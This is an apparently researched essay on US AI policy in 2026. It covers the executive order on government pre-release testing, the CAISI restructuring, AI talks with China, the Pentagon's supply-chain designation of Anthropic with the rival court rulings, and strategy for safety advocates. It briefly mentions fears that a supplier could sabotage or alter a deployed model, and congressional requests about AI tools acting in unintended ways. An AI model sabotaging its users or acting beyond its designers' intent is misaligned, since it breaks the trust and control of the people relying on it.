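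Mythos had changed the politics, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a White House committed to freeing AI from government was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Officials drafted an executive order for Trump to sign on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger "that lead", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology industry leaders.

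Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The earlier draft allowed 90 days, and eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that this cut helped persuade Trump to sign. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, calls the system a middle ground because the government gets a formal way to review models but companies can still refuse to take part.

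The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens with an attack on Biden, in which Trump takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed" on AI developers. The order then sets up a system that resembles the testing agreements made under Biden. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focuses mostly on cyber defense. Officials who would not defend "AI safety" readily defended security, although the tests are much the same under either name.

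In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much to publish. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who later questioned the AI companies' motives for raising the alarm, wrote a letter defending the center's research, which he argued made American AI more competitive (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to Lutnick, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

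### From CAISI to CAISSI

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. It also quotes Trump, who defended the new term on 4 December but said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and needed "a little bit" of care. These remarks were much milder than his "hoax" posts less than three months earlier.

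The White House was also taking more control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

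In November two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a center with no permanent director, no recent public research and a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The article reports that critics fear officials could alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

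Either could happen, but the combination with the halt in publication is worrying. A testing body that reports privately to the White House can warn the president about a dangerous model but can't warn anyone else, and outsiders can't check whether politics affected its conclusions. That problem would be just as serious under a Democratic president.

Some of the disorder seems to come from rivalry among officials who don't disagree about effective altruism. In June, Axios reported that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was also planning to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

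### Talks with China

The administration was also discussing AI risks with China, as many safety advocates had long urged. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent told reporters the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

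The idea had a partial precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's version was broader, if Bessent described it correctly, but it was unwritten and could easily be forgotten.

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had argued on 25 September that the administration and its allies were isolated in opposing government rules, and that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. The talks only partly change that picture, because Trump was prepared to discuss guardrails with Xi but had not agreed to any that would bind American companies at home. There is also no sign that AI safety groups arranged the talks, so they are better evidence that advocates got a policy they wanted than that they regained access.

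### What did the label cause?

The Trump administration made most of its early AI decisions before the accusation had fully developed. By October 2025, when Sriram Krishnan called the AI safety lobby a natural ally of the left, the administration had revoked Biden's AI order, sent Vance to Paris, renamed the AI Safety Institute and published the Action Plan. AI safety's older association with Biden could have caused some of these decisions, though Sacks's posts came too late to have done so. The 2024 Republican platform suggests that the association contributed to the repeal of Biden's order.

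In later decisions, the administration often accepted ideas from Biden's officials or Anthropic and rejected those from its own supporters, which suggests that a proposal's association with Democrats did not determine whether it succeeded. Trump expanded voluntary testing, which began under Biden with Anthropic as one of the first two companies to sign. Compulsory rules failed even when Republicans proposed them. The White House opposed Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, and the order Trump signed in June did not include the government approval that Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer had requested 18 days earlier.

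How much a proposal demanded of companies generally predicted its fate better than its author's politics did. During the September alarm, too, Elon Musk, a major Republican donor, had no more success than Dario Amodei when he called for a slowdown. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington, and Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, thought Trump was setting himself up for a fight with industry leaders and Congress. The main exception is the compulsory export controls that Lutnick placed on Anthropic in June and lifted by the end of the month.

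General opposition to regulation best explains the repeal, the order against state laws and the preference for voluntary agreements. It doesn't explain why the administration moved closer to supervising frontier models in 2026, but Mythos does. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes months of reported debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials who wanted to avoid burdening the industry, and neither position depends on a view about Democratic donors.

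Trump himself cited rivalry with China when he postponed the May order, so that explanation deserves some weight. But officials used the same rivalry to justify policies as different as lighter rules, more testing of foreign models and stricter protection of American ones, and by November Trump was discussing limits with Xi. Someone who already wanted light rules could always cite China's progress to support them.

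The evidence for industry lobbying is more direct. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that prominent executives pushed back against the May draft just before Trump postponed it, and the order he signed gave them much of what they wanted. Lobbying explains his resistance in September less well, because the heads of several leading AI companies were then asking for a slowdown, though investors and other technology companies may have been asking for the opposite.

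Concern for the stock market is a plausible motive but harder to document. eWeek points out that testing could reduce profits if it delayed new models. Trump seemed to be thinking about AI companies' finances when he complained in September that regulation could bankrupt them. There seems to be no public account of share prices deciding a particular AI policy.

These explanations are compatible with the label also having played a part. When Sacks called Trump in May, he may have talked about costs, China or who wanted the order. If he said that "doomers" were behind it, the label was part of the lobbying. Notes of those calls would settle the question, but none are public.

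### Lost jobs and lost policies

The label's effect is easiest to see in appointments. Burns's is the best-documented case of someone losing a position because of such a tie, but his tie was to a company in a dispute with the government, and the Commerce Department must have known where he had worked when it chose him. His case therefore doesn't show that the White House would reject anyone who had worked on AI safety. Officials had criticized Anthropic in 2025 for hiring Biden's staff, which would have warned anyone with a similar history. One public case probably understates the effect, because people who expect rejection don't apply and officials rarely announce whom they left off a list.

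Policy losses were large but uneven.

| Policy | When Biden left office | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to the government on training and safety tests | Compulsory for the largest models | No federal requirement |
| Government tests before release | Voluntary agreements with two companies | Voluntary agreements with five companies, and up to 30 days' early access |
| Public reports on those tests | The institute published some | Paused since June |
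| State AI laws | No federal campaign against them | An order to challenge them in court, with exceptions |
| Talks with China | Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |

The biggest loss was the duty to report. A company can now stop answering CAISI's questions, which would have broken a federal rule under Biden's order. The gain in testing depends on the companies' goodwill and on a president who could end the program as easily as he ended Biden's.

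A policy that safety advocates want may also work differently if they have no part in carrying it out. In the autumn, Trump commissioned the kind of report on AI risks that safety groups might have hoped for. According to ABC News, he assigned it to his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs and which includes Marc Andreessen.

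## Why is Anthropic the main target?

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". He gave no such order about OpenAI, whose leaders have also warned of an AI catastrophe. The administration broke with Anthropic when the company refused to change its terms of use. Anthropic also had closer ties to effective altruism and state AI laws than any other large AI company, and its chief executive had insulted Trump, but most of that was already public when the Pentagon offered the company a contract in July 2025.

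### What set Anthropic apart before 2026

Anthropic has been linked to effective altruism since its early days, through investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz and through Daniela Amodei's husband. By targeting Anthropic, an opponent could attack donors, researchers and a company together.

Anthropic also opposed the White House on state AI laws. Dario Amodei called the ban on such laws that Congress considered in 2025 "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Many Republican governors agreed, so this position was not specific to Democrats. But Anthropic was later the only major AI company to back California's SB 53. Nolan reports that Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using one state to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

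Amodei's politics made the disagreement personal. He had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he was absent from Trump's September 2025 dinner for technology executives, including OpenAI's. Anthropic had also hired several of Biden's officials. David Sacks denied that he was singling the company out and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". The "feudal warlord" remark lends his view some support, but it is ordinary for a company to oppose a bill or decline to flatter a president.

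Quartz mentions a report that Anthropic had refused to let federal law enforcement agencies use its models for domestic surveillance. The company's dispute with the Pentagon began over a similar restriction.

### The terms of use

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

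Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce either prohibition.

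In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

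The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he says it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument doesn't depend on how Anthropic's executives vote. Anthropic answered that it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

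The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the mistrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor, about the use of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

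### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

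Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump posted his order on Truth Social, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. About an hour later Hegseth wrote of the company's "defective altruism" and told every military contractor, supplier and partner to stop "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man mentioned state AI laws or the company's support for regulation.

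Agencies started to comply that day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Lin, a Biden-appointed district judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military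 during a conflict.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Also under challenge | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Nothing further |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
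| Finding on motive | Officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The judges disagreed about sabotage partly because Lin considered models already in use, while the D.C. Circuit considered the next version. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using models that are "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" such a change to Claude's behavior.

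That reasoning would apply to any company that trains AI models. During the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so its case against Anthropic depended on trust.

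Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented in Washington. She thought the 2018 law was about subversion and deceit, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its stated limits. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts' disagreement about motive matters more for the accusation against AI safety. Lin found that officials were retaliating mainly for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's ideology, and on Michael's complaint that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Neither court found that officials had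 excluded Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

### Who took Anthropic's side?

Anthropic's supporters in court did not look like a Democratic coalition. The Clearinghouse's list includes the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, the American Civil Liberties Union, former secretaries of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Trade groups for technology companies, some of which compete with Anthropic, supported it too. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters had many different reasons, and a lawyer who worries about government retaliation may have no opinion on AI risk. Clay Calvert's *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticized officials for making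 "flimsy" security allegations and for attacking a business on social media.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director who served under Democratic presidents, backed the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

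For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling bars the agencies it covers from carrying out Trump's wider ban. Appeals of both decisions could take years.

### The thaw in April and the attacks in autumn

Relations improved in April because the government wanted to use Mythos. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before it announced the model's restricted release on 7 April. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks about working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA was starting to deploy it. The government did not explain to her why it would work so closely with a company it considered a threat.

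Relations improved only partly. The Pentagon did not withdraw its designation, and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his government job the following week. A new Anthropic model led to another clash in June, the month of Howard Lutnick's export controls, and the government again cited national security, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's new AI model* (2026).

The personal attacks returned in September, after Amodei called for slower AI development and Trump answered with his "hoax" posts. Sources told Axios that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy opponent because of his politics and focus on safety. One source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach to innovation" that conflicted with Trump's agenda.

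Anthropic had also lost access earlier because of personal dislike. When some of its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, a senior official told Axios. In the same report, Trump's circle complains that Anthropic employs too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". These comments are anonymous, and the official may have been repeating office gossip, but they describe a cultural objection that Anthropic could not remove by changing its policies.

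### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic's leaders deny that it is an effective altruist organization. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said the movement is "not a theme of the organization". They are better authorities on their own beliefs than the September memo against effective altruism is. But a company can drop a label and keep the people, investors and ideas that came with it, so the denials don't change Anthropic's history with the movement.

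Amodei has also stressed how much he and the administration agree on. In October 2025 he praised Vance's view that the country should maximize AI applications that help people, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimize harmful ones. He chose the quotation carefully, since Vance had been dismissive of safety in Paris, but there was real agreement behind it. Anthropic was selling Claude to the military at the time and, like many Republicans, wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China.

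The third answer is to work with Republicans. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, was joining its board. It already employed people who had worked for Republicans, and its PAC later split its donations almost evenly between the parties. Critics can fairly call this insurance, since large companies often recruit from whichever party is in power. It gave Anthropic little protection, since Trump denounced the company as radical left about two weeks after the Liddell announcement.

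### What the dispute has cost

Anthropic's documented losses are much smaller than the losses it feared. According to Lin, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

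Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors explains most of the difference between these numbers. Losing its entire Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Losses in the billions would require many private companies to drop Anthropic as well, and Lin's order in March blocked the ban before most of them had decided whether to do so. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that her order had protected the company, so its success did not prove that the measures were harmless.

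The sources conflict on whether Anthropic has lost its federal contracts. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them in March, but the government's lawyers told Lin months later that Anthropic had not yet lost them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still be expensive for Anthropic because it lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work. Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and Axios called the prospect of further attacks worrisome for investors, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the effect on its share price.

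### Why did OpenAI fare better?

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. Sam Altman said his agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that leaked to *The Information*, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He gave his staff three reasons for the Pentagon's hostility: Anthropic had not supported Trump, it had supported AI regulation, and it had kept to its two limits. Amodei was not neutral, but each of his reasons can be checked against OpenAI's record.

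| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader called for slower AI development, September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 | Said benefits likely outweighed costs, after amendments | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 | Supported | No public support |
| Former senior Biden officials on staff | 14 | 22 |
| Leaders' political gifts | Amodei: about $214,000 to Democrats | Greg Brockman and his wife: about $25 million to MAGA Inc. |
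| White House dinner, September 2025 | Amodei absent | Chief executive invited |
| Pentagon's demand in February 2026 | Refused | Reached an agreement |

Anthropic's support for state AI laws sets it apart from OpenAI and accounts for much of Sacks's anger in 2025, but the administration kept buying Claude for months after that argument. Warnings about catastrophe don't explain why Anthropic is treated differently, since Altman has given them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown, and Trump did not ban Google. Hiring Biden's officials doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI hired more of them.

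The contract dispute best explains the timing. Anthropic had the same founders, investors and views throughout the two years in which the military used Claude without complaint, and the ban came one day after Amodei's refusal. The dispute explains the severity less well. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, as Lin noted, yet the administration ordered every agency to drop the company and every contractor to stop doing business with it. Hegseth may have acted broadly because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reason for the formal exclusion. But that reason doesn't explain a ban on business that had nothing to do with the military.

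Politics probably made the punishment harsher. Trump and Hegseth described a disagreement over two contract clauses as an attack by the radical left. It would have been much less natural to say that about OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. But OpenAI also differed from Anthropic in its policies and its answer to the Pentagon, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference mattered. A company run by Republican donors that refused the same terms would be a better comparison, but no such company has publicly done so.

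Michael's email of 4 March is some evidence that the Pentagon cared more about the contract than about Anthropic's politics. He thought a deal was close, five days after Trump had called the company's people "nut jobs". Lin interpreted the email less charitably, as a sign that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

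## Should AI safety advocates stay out of party politics or choose a side?

AI safety advocates have to engage in politics, because most of what they want requires a law or a government agency, but they can do so without tying themselves to a party, as several essays from within the movement recommend. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 has made siding with them more attractive, since the friendlier party will soon control both chambers of Congress. But Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029, and most of those bills will also need four Republican votes in the Senate.

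### What Democrats plan for the new Congress

Democrats want to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). On 3 January 2027 they will gain the power to subpoena witnesses, and Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report cases in which their AI tools did things the designers had not intended.

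Lori Trahan's plans are among the closest to what safety groups want. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in the summer. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Trahan describes this as turning an "emerging bipartisan consensus" into law, but Obernolte has not joined the revised bill.

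Safety advocates will have to compete for attention even among their allies. Chuck Schumer has named the energy costs of data centers as a priority. Hakeem Jeffries has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" by Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). That department houses the government's AI testing center, so Republicans who might have voted to strengthen the center could end up defending Lutnick instead. By 4 December, Democrats were also turning their attention to AI's worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

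Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year.

### The case for working with both parties

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then keeps tweeting about zoning reform. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as AI licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on housing or immigration. It recommends that safety organizations look for champions on both the left and the right and endorse no candidates,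 except perhaps over AI. It also recommends that their public figures keep quiet about other causes.

Opponents use AI safety advocates' political views on unrelated issues against them. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly because its chief executive has advocated open borders, and calls safety evaluators "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". An opinion on immigration doesn't affect whether someone can measure a model's abilities, but a Republican legislator who reads the article may trust METR's results less.

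The essay's main evidence is climate change. Its author argues that the oil and gas industry deliberately made the issue look left-wing because "a polarized issue is a stalled issue", and that activists helped by campaigning on many other subjects. A commenter called this too simple and pointed out that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly divided on climate action.

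American climate policy also shows that one party can sometimes pass a major law alone, but it suggests that such a law is easy to reverse. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, and in 2025 Republicans dismantled much of it. A duty to test AI models probably couldn't pass the same way, because the procedure mainly covers taxes and spending.

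Even if advocates are careful, a bipartisan strategy may also become impossible. Once many voters care about a subject, the parties have an incentive to take opposite positions on it. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* describes AI as widely disliked but "very low salience", meaning that few people base their vote on it. If that lasts, legislators have more room to bargain quietly. But a disaster that made Congress act might also make voters care about AI, ending legislators' freedom to bargain quietly.

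In *The Flood*, a mid-2026 essay on the fortunes that AI company employees are about to make, Leicht proposes a different way to reach both parties. He wants donors to fund many separate groups, each able to explain AI safety to a different political camp. A populist on the left may refuse to meet anyone tied to an AI company, while a candidate on the right may refuse a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate has to appeal to all of these camps. Leicht argues that separate groups would also be harder to attack, because opponents can easily raise money and run advertisements against one tight cluster of effective altruist funders.

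Leicht's main example is the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht accepts that ARI's strategy of waiting for a better deal was reasonable, but fears that such attacks scare off politicians who want to propose compromises.

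So far, ARI's strategy has produced a stronger proposal but not a law. Trahan now calls requirements that once seemed the best she could get from a Republican Congress "table stakes". But the stronger version still lacks Obernolte's support.

Some cross-party alliances already exist. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), two AI advisers who served different presidents agree that both parties could support some steps.

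The declaration's website reports a poll in which 80 percent of voters preferred its vision of AI. That is weak evidence, because the pollsters asked voters to choose between a vision in which humans stay in charge and society protects children, and one of fast progress without heavy rules. Hardly anyone would object to protecting children, and a broad declaration doesn't show which rules its supporters would accept in a bill.

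### The case for siding with the Democrats

One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* called the AI safety community's failure to join the left one of its biggest missed opportunities. He argued that the left already wants to restrict AI, while the right mostly wants to speed up industry and win an arms race. He also argued that people went to work at AI companies because the movement disliked the left. In his view, advocates with more left-wing instincts would have distrusted the profit motive and opposed the companies from outside.

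Another participant replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so disagrees with AI safety's basic premise that the technology will be extremely powerful. This objection has weakened since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. The same participant also argued that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 and could win it again, which is still true after November's elections.

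Leicht gives the practical argument for a Democratic strategy, although he rejects it. Its supporters say that Democrats will drive any regulation of technology and that a Democrat can't win without labor unions and child safety groups, so advocates should accept those allies and put their money into one coherent campaign. The election strengthens this argument because Democrats will decide which bills get hearings. Leicht replies that extra money achieves little once a politician cares about AI, so donors should first persuade more politicians in both parties.

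*American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, an essay from Trump's first year back in office, gives a reason to choose a side that has little to do with AI. It argues that his administration is attacking democratic norms with shocking speed, and that the whole world would suffer if the United States became authoritarian. Someone who believes this may have a duty to oppose him. But for an AI safety group, defending democracy would be the kind of second cause that the LessWrong essay warns against. Individual donors can support both causes with less risk, though their donations are public record.

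Democrats may also be less reliable allies than they seem. According to AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down*, Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul resisted stronger AI laws because of pressure from technology donors. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Democrats in Illinois seemed happy to take money from Leading the Future, the network opposing strict regulation. A party that can count on safety advocates' support has less reason to resist such donors.

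The administration isn't uniformly hostile either. On 29 September, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump published an accord on AI signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. It is much weaker than a law, but it shows the White House would still deal with Anthropic on safety.

The choice depends largely on how soon the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive before January 2029, Trump's officials will make the urgent decisions, and a Democratic Congress can only pressure them. People who expect rapid progress therefore have the strongest reason to keep talking to Republicans, even if they dislike them. If the systems take ten years to arrive, advocates have more time to build support within a party and wait for it to win the presidency.

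### The case for investing in the right

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks AI safety advocates are ignoring potential allies. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) notes that most advocates lean left while Republicans control the government. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. He argued in the talk that superintelligence would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of his time on the last four because he had found that many people considered extinction too speculative or too distant.

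Miller called the talk "pretty successful", citing good questions and interest from conservative media. That is his own assessment, and an audience's interest doesn't guarantee votes. The defeat of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws is better evidence that conservative allies matter. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Woolf that Josh Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to say they had to "burn this proposal to the ground".

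Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, had expected to support Miller's effort but objected that the talk demonized much of the AI safety community. Miller had said that "Rationalists" belonged to a cult that treats superintelligence as a god. Sotala feared that listeners would dismiss the people who knew most about making AI safe. Miller replied that regulation wasn't enough and that society had to stigmatize anyone building superintelligence. He also thought technical safety work often just made companies look responsible. His approach might win conservatives over to a ban while making them less willing to fund the research or trust the tests that other advocates want.

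A gentler approach is to emphasize what Republicans already care about. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that Republican criticism of Biden's AI policy was mostly vague or about bias, and that Republicans had not specifically called for closing the AI Safety Institute. The institute survived, with a new name and more emphasis on security. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay written after the 2024 election, asked readers who saw Trump's victory as a disaster to keep an open mind.

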